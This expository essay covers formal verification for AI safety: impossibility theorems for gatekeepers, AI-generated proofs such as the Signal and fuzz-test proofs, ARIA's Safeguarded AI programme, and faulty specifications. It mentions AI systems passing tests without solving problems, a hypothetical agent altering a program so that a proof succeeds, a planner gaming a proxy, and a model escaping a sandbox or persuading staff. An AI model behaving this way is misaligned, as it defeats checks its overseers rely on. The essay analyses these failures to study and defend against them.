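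**Theorem 2.** Suppose a rule judges programs only by their visible behaviour, and take either the set of programs that satisfy it or the set that violate it. That set is confirmable if and only if a computer can list finite records of events such that a program belongs to the set exactly when its behaviour extends a listed record.

If such a list exists, the gatekeeper runs the program until its behaviour matches a record on it. If not, one can again build programs whose status depends on whether M stops. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" can therefore have a complete rulebook, because a finite record can show that a program meets it, but no finite record can do this for "never acts without permission", so it can't have one.

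Pérez-Acle also shows that every sound rulebook for safety fails to certify some safe program. If the rulebook's verifier is n bits long, that program is n bits plus a constant. It searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't certify such a program, so the program never performs the operation and is safe. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) similarly proves that any fixed sound verifier fails to certify compliant cases above some level of complexity.

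**Theorem 3.** All three requirements are decidable if only the first T steps count and, for response, only a fixed number of inputs. But for every checker that is always right about safety within T steps, there are programs with code length proportional to log T on which the checker's running time t satisfies c × g(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀. Here ℓ is the length of the checker's input, g gives the time needed to simulate one program inside another, and c and c₀ are constants. Similar bounds hold for confidentiality and response.

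Running a program for T steps shows what it does in that time. No infallible checker can always be much faster, because a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts, making any prediction that arrives early enough wrong. Where simulation takes little compute, an infallible check in advance can therefore take about as long as running the program in a sealed test environment.

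**Theorem 4.** Let P be the set of permitted programs and O the set of programs that the gatekeeper must admit. There is a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict, admits everything in O and admits nothing outside P if and only if there is a decidable set A with O ⊆ A ⊆ P. If the gatekeeper is allowed to never reach a verdict on some programs, A only has to be confirmable.

The proof is that the programs a successful gatekeeper admits form such a set, and given such a set, the gatekeeper can admit its members.

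### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the limits to general AI systems that change their own code. The main result (Theorem 1) is that no universal algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive system infallibly, completely and tractably. It combines three classical theorems:

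- **Rice (Theorem 2).** If some computable behaviours have a property and others lack it, no algorithm decides for every program whether its behaviour has it. Suppose that doing nothing forever lacks the property. A program that runs M and then behaves in a way that has the property will have it exactly if M stops.
- **Gödel (Theorem 3).** Any consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic and has a computable list of axioms leaves some statement neither provable nor refutable. The proof constructs a statement equivalent to its own unprovability.
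- **Trakhtenbrot (Theorem 4).** In a language with at least one two-place relation, no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. The proof turns a machine into a sentence that some finite structure satisfies exactly if the machine stops.

Theorem 5 combines these into two cases. A verifier for an unlimited range of inputs faces the first two obstacles. On a limited range, a verifier can check one fixed system, but no algorithm can certify all finite systems. Theorem 6 shows that if the specification language is rich enough, the check can be PSPACE-hard even for one fixed environment. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, because the language can express all such problems. If some of these problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists believe, no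 verifier can be sound, complete and fast in every case.

Theorem 7 applies to a computable rule Φ that updates each program to its next version, where programs that behave the same have next versions that behave the same. Suppose the program that never outputs anything lacks a property P both before and after the update, and Φ turns at least one program with P into one without it. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its next version both have P or both lack it. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, because whether the update preserves a program's status depends only on the program's behaviour, and it does so for some behaviours but not others.

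The theorem does not establish Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certificates. If each update to the delivery robot changes the pattern on its display but not its speed limiter, its behaviour never stops changing, yet one proof shows that every future version obeys the speed limit. Undecidability rules out a method that works for all programs, but engineers can still design a particular system so that a proof exists.

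Theorem 8 concerns AI systems that supervise other AI systems. If each supervisor can run any computation and modifies itself under a rule like the one in Theorem 7, the same problem returns at every level, and the top supervisor always lacks a certificate. But the checker at the top can instead be a small, fixed program, since such a program can check a proof about a far more complicated one.

Theorem 9 covers verifiers that observe a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs at each stage and approve the system if all the observed behaviour is correct. For each such verifier, there is a sequence of systems that it always approves even though they all violate the requirement. The proof uses systems that behave correctly on the observed inputs and incorrectly elsewhere. This is a serious limit on testing, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that analyses the code.

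Kang and Kim (2026) show in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that better AI cannot remove these limits by suggesting proofs. Where a question is undecidable, any computable search that always stops will stop without an answer in infinitely many cases that have one. A better system still finds more of the proofs that exist, which could be very valuable in practice.

### What refusal costs

The usual reply to the impossibility results is that a gatekeeper can refuse any program it can't prove safe, even if that means rejecting some safe ones. Linux already does this with eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the core of the operating system. Sound bounds on neural networks involve the same trade-off.

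How many safe programs are rejected depends on the method. Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule that admits only machines that don't contain the forbidden operation. Among all machines with three states, it admitted 71.9% of the safe ones, but with five states it admitted only 47.3%. More careful methods did much better. They determined whether a program was safe for 98.2% of 483,641 very short programs, and made no errors. Programs like those designed to defeat a checker were also rare among random programs, but the programs that agents write aren't random.

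For language-model agents, the effect of runtime enforcement on success varies by task. The gate that Yu and colleagues built made airline agents succeed more consistently. In a banking test, it allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or had paid before, so it blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only on the bill itself. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks this could be due to chance. Developers can look for such problems before deployment by replaying records of successful work. In those records, one early rule would have blocked 95.9% of the calls it applied to.

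Refusing can also be dangerous. If each fast crossing saves a minute, a trip under the shield takes two minutes longer than one with three fast crossings. The delay hardly matters for a parcel, but someone could die if the robot is carrying a defibrillator. Suppose the makers decide that the robot must always take the fastest route in an emergency. Three fast crossings break the 0.003 limit, so these trips would be both obligatory and forbidden, and by Theorem 4 no gatekeeper could satisfy both rules. Somebody would have to raise the limit for emergencies or accept the delay.

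## How much of the proving can AI do, and what do the proofs cover?

A gatekeeper that rejects every program without a proof is useful only if someone can find the proofs. For decades, finding them took experts years, even for small programs. In 2026, AI systems began finding them in weeks for software that people use every day.

### A prover nobody has to trust

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq are languages in which an author writes out every step of a proof. A small program, the proof checker, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps under a fixed list of rules.

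Suppose the delivery robot's speed limiter passes on either the commanded speed c or 6 km/h, whichever is lower. The theorem is that min(c, 6) ≤ 6 for every c. An AI system might first argue that min(c, 6) ≤ c and c ≤ 6, so the output is at most 6. The checker rejects this because nothing in the proof shows that c ≤ 6. The AI system then splits the problem into two cases. If c is at most 6, the output is c, which is at most 6. If c is higher, the output is 6. The checker accepts this proof, which is as good as one by a mathematician, regardless of how many attempts failed before it. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that when language models produce proofs, "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the models have to try again.

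This also makes proofs a good training exercise. AI systems trained on ordinary programming tasks sometimes learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) points out that this is much harder when the program must be correct in every case.

But checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem is the one people wanted. An AI system could prove an easier statement instead, or add an axiom that assumes the answer. So people have to specify the statement in advance and look at which axioms the proof uses.

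The largest Lean proof so far comes from mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents proved that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. They followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof and wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded once they had a shared map of which theorems depended on which, and an occasional hint from a researcher about what to prove next. People can trust the result without reading the 13 million lines because the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the final statement matches the one in Lean's main mathematical library.

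Fermat's statement fits on one line, though. "This app keeps messages private" takes far more work to state.

### What proofs used to cost

The classic example of formal verification before AI is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which controls other programs' access to memory and devices. Its verification, published in 2009, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 23 lines of proof per line of code. At the same effort per line of code, verifying a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years. This estimate is probably too low, since Ammann notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

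HACMS, a programme run by the American military research agency DARPA, put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and had red teams attack them. The components withstood the attacks. Few other organisations did the same, mostly because of the cost.

### From crash tests to theorems

Programmers often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project fuzzes open-source libraries, the shared code that other programs use for jobs such as opening images. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library.

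In October 2026, Anthropic and a formal-methods company called Theorem turned some of these tests into theorems. A fuzz test can show that a program survived the inputs it received, while the theorem covers all inputs up to a certain size. The work, announced in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), went roughly as follows:

1. The team took an existing test and compiled it, together with its library, into machine code for RISC-V, a type of processor.
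2. They wrote down the test's expected outcome as a property of that machine code.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the property.
4. Rocq's checker accepted or rejected the proof.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without crashing, misusing memory or failing any of its built-in checks.

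Within a few weeks, Claude had proved that 239 entry points in 123 libraries were free of memory errors. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per entry point (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Along the way, Claude found and patched bugs that had gone undetected for years. Attackers often exploit memory errors to take over a computer, so ruling them out is valuable even though the property sounds modest.

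It is still a modest property. A library can satisfy it and still display the wrong photo, or have a fault in a function that the test never calls. Claude also found no proof for some entry points, and Anthropic published the specifications for those so that others could try. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the guarantee only helps people who install the patch.

The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, and a model of how Linux and the processor behave. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors rather than RISC-V, and with glibc, a more complicated version of the standard C library. The security researcher Malte Leip illustrates the difference with the routine for comparing two pieces of text, which has 14 instructions in the simple C library on RISC-V and 316 in the glibc version used on his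 x86 processor.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers one small x86 program from start to exit. The proof still assumes one specific processor and allows the program to crash during start-up, before its main part begins.

### Why prove things about machine code?

Proofs about machine code are much longer than proofs about the source code that programmers write, but they depend on fewer assumptions. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a bug in the compiler can turn a correct program into a faulty one. A proof about the machine code doesn't have to assume that the compiler is correct, because it covers the compiler's output.

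kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, gives an example of what can go wrong at a lower level. The program was a version of zlib, which compresses data, and it came with a proof in Lean. Fuzzing it turned up a buffer overflow, a classic memory error, in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that runs Lean programs. The proof about zlib was correct but did not cover the runtime. A proof about the complete machine code would have had to include it.

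### The Signal proofs

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs of a much richer set of properties. They concern Signal, a messaging app, whose phones first agree on a secret key in a "handshake" and then keep replacing it as they exchange messages. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved among other things that:

- an attacker who steals a key today cannot read earlier messages (forward secrecy),
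- after an attacker has temporarily broken into a phone, later messages become private again (post-compromise security), and
- nobody can pass off a message as coming from someone else (authentication).

In AlphaProof Code, one AI agent writes the specifications with human guidance, and people review all of them. A formal model describes what each instruction does on a 64-bit ARM processor. A team of prover agents then searches for proofs without human help, and Lean checks each proof against the approved specification. The project took four weeks.

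The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor rules. (The summary of the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as "over three million lines" of proof.) People don't have to read the proof, but an error in the trusted lines could make the guarantee worthless. The trusted part is three times as long as the entire seL4 program.

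Chaudhuri and colleagues used two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof assumes encryption can't be broken, so an attacker can copy, mix and replay messages but can read one only with its key. A computational proof is more realistic, because it covers any attacker with feasible computing power and shows that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of the basic ciphers it uses. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. Protection against a future quantum computer has only a symbolic proof, and only for the handshake.

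To check that the specifications were not too weak, the team put two old Signal bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases, the agents proved that the faulty version violated a security theorem. This is reassuring because a specification that any program could meet would have missed both bugs, but two bugs are a small sample.

The team verified a small command-line program that uses Signal's library for conversations between two people, not the phone app. They expect the results to apply to the apps if they run the same code unchanged. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists what else they left out: group chats, accounts on several devices, key generation, and side channels, such as an attacker learning a secret from how long a calculation takes. The proofs also assume that the basic ciphers are secure. The method takes a lot of computing power,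 and Chaudhuri said there was "a long distance to go" before it could cover all the world's software.

Both projects began with much of the work of deciding what to prove already done. Fuzz tests defined which outcomes counted as failures, and cryptographers had spent decades defining terms such as forward secrecy. Microsoft had a similar advantage when it used AI agents to help verify parts of its own cryptographic library, because published standards specify exactly what the library's algorithms must compute (Microsoft, *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*). AI systems have become very good at proving such statements, but this doesn't show that they would do as well where nobody has yet worked out what to prove.

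### Securing what surrounds an AI system

Every AI system depends on a lot of ordinary software, and AI-written proofs could make that software much safer. For the delivery robot, these proofs might cover the following parts.

| Part of the robot | What a proof could establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Program that opens camera images | No image can crash it | Whether the neural network sees the pedestrian |
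| Encrypted link to the depot | Nobody outside can forge a command | Whether the depot sends sensible commands |
| Operating-system kernel | A hacked map program cannot alter the speed limiter | Whether the route is safe |
| Speed limiter | No command above 6 km/h reaches the motors | Whether 6 km/h is slow enough |

The same applies to a company that runs a powerful AI model inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer. The model might escape by exploiting a memory error in the operating system. A proof could rule that out, provided the computer behaves as the proof assumes. The proof would not stop the model from persuading an employee to give it a password. Likewise, a verified encrypted link protects any instruction the AI system sends, whether harmful or harmless.

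Not every part of AI infrastructure is worth verifying. In June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving surveyed experts about which parts are worth verifying and which are feasible to verify. The answers can differ. A program that opens images may be easy to verify but matter little if the robot using it can safely restart after a crash. The software that keeps a dangerous model in its sandbox matters far more, but it is larger and harder to describe completely.

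Proofs could even cover the code that runs a neural network, showing that the computer does the network's arithmetic correctly, but the network could still make a terrible decision. A proof about its decisions would still need a specification and, usually, a world model. Making proofs easier to produce should help with simple checks on what the network does, such as the speed limiter and the gates on tool calls.

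Proofs also help when AI systems write more code than people can read. Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have humans review it. Reviewers could then spend their time on the specification, which for software like Signal is far shorter than the proof.

### Britain's gatekeeper programme changes course

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set out to apply proofs to the decisions themselves. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began under David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in business and in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. A gatekeeper would check the AI system's proposals before they took effect. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would help build a consensus that powerful AI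 should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

The programme had three strands. The first would build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, the second would train AI systems to use those tools, and the third would apply the results to real problems.

In November 2025, ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so general models would probably soon have most of the necessary skills, which made a team dedicated to training specialised models seem much less valuable. Dalrymple also thought that probably no applicant would be good enough to fund. On hearing this, ARIA's technology chief suggested stopping the selection immediately, and the chief executive agreed. The £18 million meant for the strand went to the tools instead.

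The decision now looks right. Less than a year later, general models from Anthropic and Google were writing proofs far larger than seL4's, and Anthropic's Fermat proof came from a general-purpose research model.

ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned towards cybersecurity. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot, in case companies decided not to release high-risk models openly. On the programme's website, Ammann and colleagues write that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis behind this plan. Projects already under way could finish, including one on supply chains for medicines.

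Nora Ammann took over as director, with Dalrymple staying on as an adviser, and published a new plan in May 2026. According to the plan, AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would now concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with secure software. Dalrymple had earlier suggested a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In 2026 ARIA invited some teams to build and verify critical components and others to attack them.

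A water company can install a verified firewall without waiting for an international agreement. But the firewall protects the company from attacks, whereas the gatekeeper was supposed to restrain the AI system itself. Faster proving does little about the second reason for the change, because a developer who doesn't want a gatekeeper can still release a model without one.

ARIA doesn't treat AI provers as a complete answer in its new plan either. Ammann writes that how much they can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. As they take over the search for proofs, trust in the results depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so ARIA is also funding tools to help people write and audit those, and research on how the people affected could have a say in them.

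## How do we know the formal specification says what people meant?

People who spend years on a proof have time to notice that they are proving the wrong thing. They have much less time when an AI prover finishes overnight. The prover searches for any proof the checker will accept, and a careless specification often has a very short one. As proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of the remaining errors will therefore be in the specification, which no proof checker can compare with what people wanted.

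Writing a specification by hand can also uncover faults before any proof begins. Runtime Verification's *Correctness Is Not Optional* describes how the company's engineers verified part of the Linux code that isolates programs on a shared computer from one another. They found a bug while still writing the specification. They also learned that AI speeds up some proofs but sometimes gets the specification wrong.

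A formal statement is faithful if it matches the intention behind it. In autoformalisation, an AI system translates ordinary language into formal statements. The faithfulness of a formal statement is harder to check than that of a world model, because engineers can compare a world model with recordings of the real system, but nobody can record an intention. If the people involved want different things, no translation can be faithful to all of them.

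### Too weak, too strong, or missing a case

A specification that is too weak accepts behaviour that people would reject. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also have required every shared element to appear in the result. The delivery robot that never leaves the depot likewise satisfies a specification that is too weak.

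*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) shows that there are many ways to specify even a simple task wrongly. In one example, a program receives a sorted list and a number, and must return the first position where the number occurs, counting from zero, or −1 if it doesn't occur. A specification for this program consists of an assumption about the input and a requirement on the output.

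| Fault in the specification | Case that exposes it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It assumes that each number is larger than the one before | The list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 is valid | The proof doesn't cover lists with repeats |
| It doesn't assume that the list is sorted | The list 3, 2, 3 is not valid | A correct program may fail verification |
| It leaves out the answer −1 | The number 24 is not in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | A correct program fails verification |
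| It accepts any position where the number occurs | For the number 20 in that list, it accepts position 3 instead of 1 | A faulty program can pass |

If a requirement is too strict, somebody will probably notice, because correct programs will fail. An assumption that is too strict is harder to notice because it makes the proof easier, leaving fewer cases to cover.

### An assumption that can never hold

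In the extreme case, the assumption excludes everything. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tests of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers started from the correct step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45, because 3ˣ⁺² = 3ˣ × 3² = 5 × 9. They then changed 45 to 51, which made the step false, and gave it to a translator called Kimina.

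A faithful translation would be "for every real number x, if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". This is false, because 3ˣ = 5 when x is about 1.465, and 3ˣ⁺² is then 45. But Kimina made x a natural number, so 3ˣ could only be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, never 5. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the formal statement was true and a prover could prove it. The proof would have been just as easy with any other number in place of 51. When the step was correct, with 45, Kimina had rightly made x a real number.

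The same thing could easily happen to the delivery robot. Suppose a rule requires the robot to brake for pedestrians whenever its speed is above 6, and the author means kilometres per hour but the model uses metres per second. The speed limiter never lets the robot exceed 6 metres per second, so the rule never applies, and a controller that ignores pedestrians would satisfy it.

### A stand-in that fails once something optimises for it

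Goodhart's law affects simple measurements in a specification as well as neural networks that stand in for human concepts.

Suppose the robot's makers define a collision as an impact on the front bumper, which registers 95% of collisions when the robot drives forwards. On one route, the true collision probability is 0.004, so the measured probability is 0.0038 and the plan fails the 0.003 limit. A planner then searches for a plan that passes and finds one in which the robot crosses in reverse, where the front bumper registers only 5% of collisions. The true probability rises to 0.01, but the measured probability falls to 0.0005. The new plan passes with a correct proof, although it is more than twice as dangerous as the one that failed. The bumper was a good measure for the first plan, but searching for a plan that passes can favour one whose collisions the bumper misses.

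In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested autoformalisation by having GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation compiles if Lean accepts it as well formed, but it can still have the wrong meaning. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

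On a single attempt, 54 translations compiled, and 45 of those (83%) were accepted as faithful. The team then let the model see the compiler's error messages and try again. This time 203 compiled, but only 127 of those (63%) were accepted. The feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but compiling became a weaker sign of faithfulness once the model could work towards it. Part of the drop may be because the extra statements that compiled were probably harder. One of the agent's translations was supposed to state a condition on every loop in a region, but the version that compiled no longer used the loop, so the condition was always true.

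### How often AI systems get it wrong

When the agent had search and drafting tools as well as the compiler, 87.2% of its translations compiled, and the two judges accepted 57.7% of its translations. Zhang and colleagues had people check the judges' decisions. Reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections as real errors, and an expert agreed with 67 of 70 acceptances. After correcting for both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances, about 61% of the translations were faithful.

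Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, the only judge in this comparison, accepted 83% of the single-attempt translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own. A review by other AI systems attributed 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors and most of the others to the judge. Nobody checked the accepted translations, and both newer models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, AI systems seem to be getting good at translating textbook mathematics, where the original statement is usually complete and precise.

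False statements are a harder test, and they matter to anyone who uses a prover to find mistakes. Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematical problems and had a language model make each one false. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and a separate AI prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If a false step became a provable statement, the translator had "silently corrected" it.

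All four systems that developers had specially trained for translation often corrected false steps. Goedel, which was best at translating correct steps, was also the most likely to correct false ones on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suspect this happens because the training rewards statements that turn out to be provable. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less. The test can miss errors, though, because a translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

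Program specifications are closer to what safety requires. Agarwal and colleagues gave AI agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and asked them to write specifications in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. They tested each specification on an average of about 230 cases. Many of these came from "hacks", inputs that competitors devised to break each other's programs. A specification passed only if it classified every case correctly.

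The best agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 77.8% of the problems. Two other frontier models of early 2026 passed on 51% and 58%, and three open-weight models on 22% to 26%. Many of the failures came from specifications that were too weak. GPT-5.3 Codex passed on 76.6% of the problems when the tests included only cases the specification should accept, but on 57.8% when they also included cases it should reject. The agents had seen three sample cases for each problem, and the specification should accept all three. The agents also often wrote faulty specifications for problems they could solve. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification, it wrote a correct program for 153.

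Contradictory assumptions seem to be rare in AI-written specifications. In *VerusEval* (2026), almost none failed a check for false preconditions. Yet researchers could prove equivalence to a reference version for fewer than half of the specifications that the verifier had accepted. Some of the others may also be equivalent, because each proof attempt had only 20 seconds. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), on another program verifier, likewise found few logically inconsistent specifications. Far more did not compile or were insufficient for a proof.

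### Can another AI system find the mistakes?

An AI judge is the cheapest reviewer, but it misses many errors. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge 191 of its own specifications that had failed at least one test, and it approved 49, about a quarter. A model that misread a problem when writing the specification may well misread it again when judging.

*Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration* (2026) compared three AI judges with a rule that used only a specification's length. The rule scored 0.88 for telling faulty specifications from good ones, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. The judges scored between 0.81 and 0.89, and none differed significantly from the rule. These results may reflect the test as much as the judges, since a set in which length reveals the faulty specifications can't show whether a judge understands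 them. Also, none of the three judges was a leading model by late 2026.

### The wrong constant in libcrux

People make these mistakes too. The company Cryspen maintains libcrux, an open-source cryptography library, and has verified parts of it. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reported an error in the library's specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. (Symbolic Software was in an open dispute with Cryspen, which it calls "CE Labs".)

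ML-KEM shortens numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand a number x, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing, then drop the remainder:

(3,329 × x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ

The specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. That number is half of 3,329, rounded down, and it is correct for the shortening step, which divides by 3,329. The author had apparently used the same constant for both steps. When d is 1, the specification expanded 0 to 832 instead of 0, and 1 to 2,496 instead of 1,665.

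The program itself used the right constant, so any serious attempt to prove that it met the specification would have failed and exposed the error. But the project's settings made the proof tool accept that part without checking it, and the error remained for 18 months.

On the same day, Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had so far found a bug in the library's verified code. Bhargavan also described an older library, HACL\*, whose developers twice found errors in its specifications over nine years. They then had to change the code as well as the proofs, which suggests that the code had matched the incorrect specifications.

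*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

AI provers could make an error like the one in ML-KEM more harmful. An agent asked to make the program and the specification agree could replace the right constant in the program with the wrong one from the specification. The proof would then succeed, but the program would no longer follow the standard.

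### What each check can catch

A solver can look for a case that meets all of a specification's assumptions. This check takes little effort and would have caught the claim about 3ˣ = 5 and the robot's braking rule with the wrong unit. It wouldn't catch an assumption that excludes only some real cases, such as lists with repeats.

Planting deliberate faults can show that a specification is too weak. Lahiri recommends taking correct examples, altering the outputs, and counting how many of the altered versions the specification rejects. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3. GPT-4's specification rejects the altered results 2, 3, 5 and 2, 2, 3, but it accepts 2 alone and the empty list. The corrected version rejects all four. Google DeepMind used the same idea when it put two old bugs back into Signal's code. The method finds only weaknesses that somebody thinks to test.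 The makers of the delivery robot would discover the problem with the bumper if they planted a collision from behind, but they might not think to do so until the robot had learned to reverse.

If the original wording is ambiguous, it helps to compare several candidate specifications. Software searches for a case that one candidate accepts and another rejects, and a person decides which is right. For instance, "keep the collision risk low" could become a limit on a robot's risk per trip or per crossing. A plan with one fast crossing might meet the limit per trip but exceed the limit per crossing, so the robot's makers would decide whether that plan is acceptable. Comparing candidates can't reveal a mistake that they all share.

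Another AI system can translate the formal statement back into English without seeing the original. A mathematician who read "for every natural number x" in the translation would notice Kimina's mistake. But a translator that silently corrects errors when translating into Lean might also correct them when translating back, and the English would then look right even though the formula was wrong.

Two authors can each write a specification independently, and a prover can then try to show that the two are equivalent. This would almost certainly expose a slip like the 1,664, because another author would be unlikely to copy the same constant into the same place. But both authors can still misread an unclear sentence in the same way. Zhang and colleagues note that different language models make correlated errors, so AI systems are less independent than they appear. A failed comparison can also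 be hard to interpret. When Zhang and colleagues tried to match 183 pairs of accepted translations, the prover confirmed that 113 were equivalent and could not settle the other 70.

### Can people review what they cannot read?

All these checks still depend on somebody who knows what the specification should say. Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". He proposes intent formalization, in which an AI system turns a person's informal request into specifications that software can check, and asks the person about anything unclear. Autoformalisation normally starts from a complete statement, but a request such as "remove duplicates from this list" is incomplete. It could mean keeping one copy of each number, or removing every number that occurs more than once. Intent formalization may produce anything from a few examples to a full logical specification,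 depending on how much reliability the job needs.

A system called TiCoder uses examples to check what the user meant. It writes several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. For example, if the user says the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] are not [2, 2], TiCoder discards every program that keeps repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%.

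The developers approved examples rather than formulas, so the result gives some reason to think people could check a specification without reading logic. But there were only 15 developers, all programmers, and the tasks were short functions. Lahiri says richer ways of reviewing specifications, such as explaining formal properties in plain language, are largely unexplored.

People who can read logic don't always review translations well either. Zhang and colleagues used a statement about sets of matrices that are closed under products and inverses. The formal version was false because Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. Three expert reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Reviewers also need the surrounding text. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) includes cases that nobody can settle from the original and its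 translation alone. Four experts spent about eight person-months marking where translations matched their originals for that paper.

Examples are also less useful for limits on probability. Someone who lives beside one of the robot's roads can say whether a trip was acceptable, but no single trip shows whether the limit should be 0.003 or 0.001. A reviewer would have to judge frequencies instead, such as the number of collisions a day across the fleet.

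## What does a guarantee establish when the model of the world may be wrong?

Suppose everyone agrees that the delivery robot's collision probability may be at most 0.003 per trip, and the formula states exactly that. The verifier still checks the robot's plan only against a model of the world. If slow crossings are riskier than the model assumes, a plan can have a correct proof and still exceed the limit on real roads.

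### Chance, uncertain numbers and omitted events

The robot's makers don't know whether a driver will brake late on the next trip. If they know how often drivers do, they can give late braking a probability in the model. If they don't know how often, that probability is uncertain. The model may also omit events the makers never thought of, such as water from a burst main freezing across the road.

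Exact probabilities represent chance, but not uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A verifier that assumes that each slow crossing has a 0.0005 probability of collision calculates a probability of 0.0015 for three slow crossings, whether the 0.0005 was estimated from ten million crossings or guessed.

### A range instead of a number

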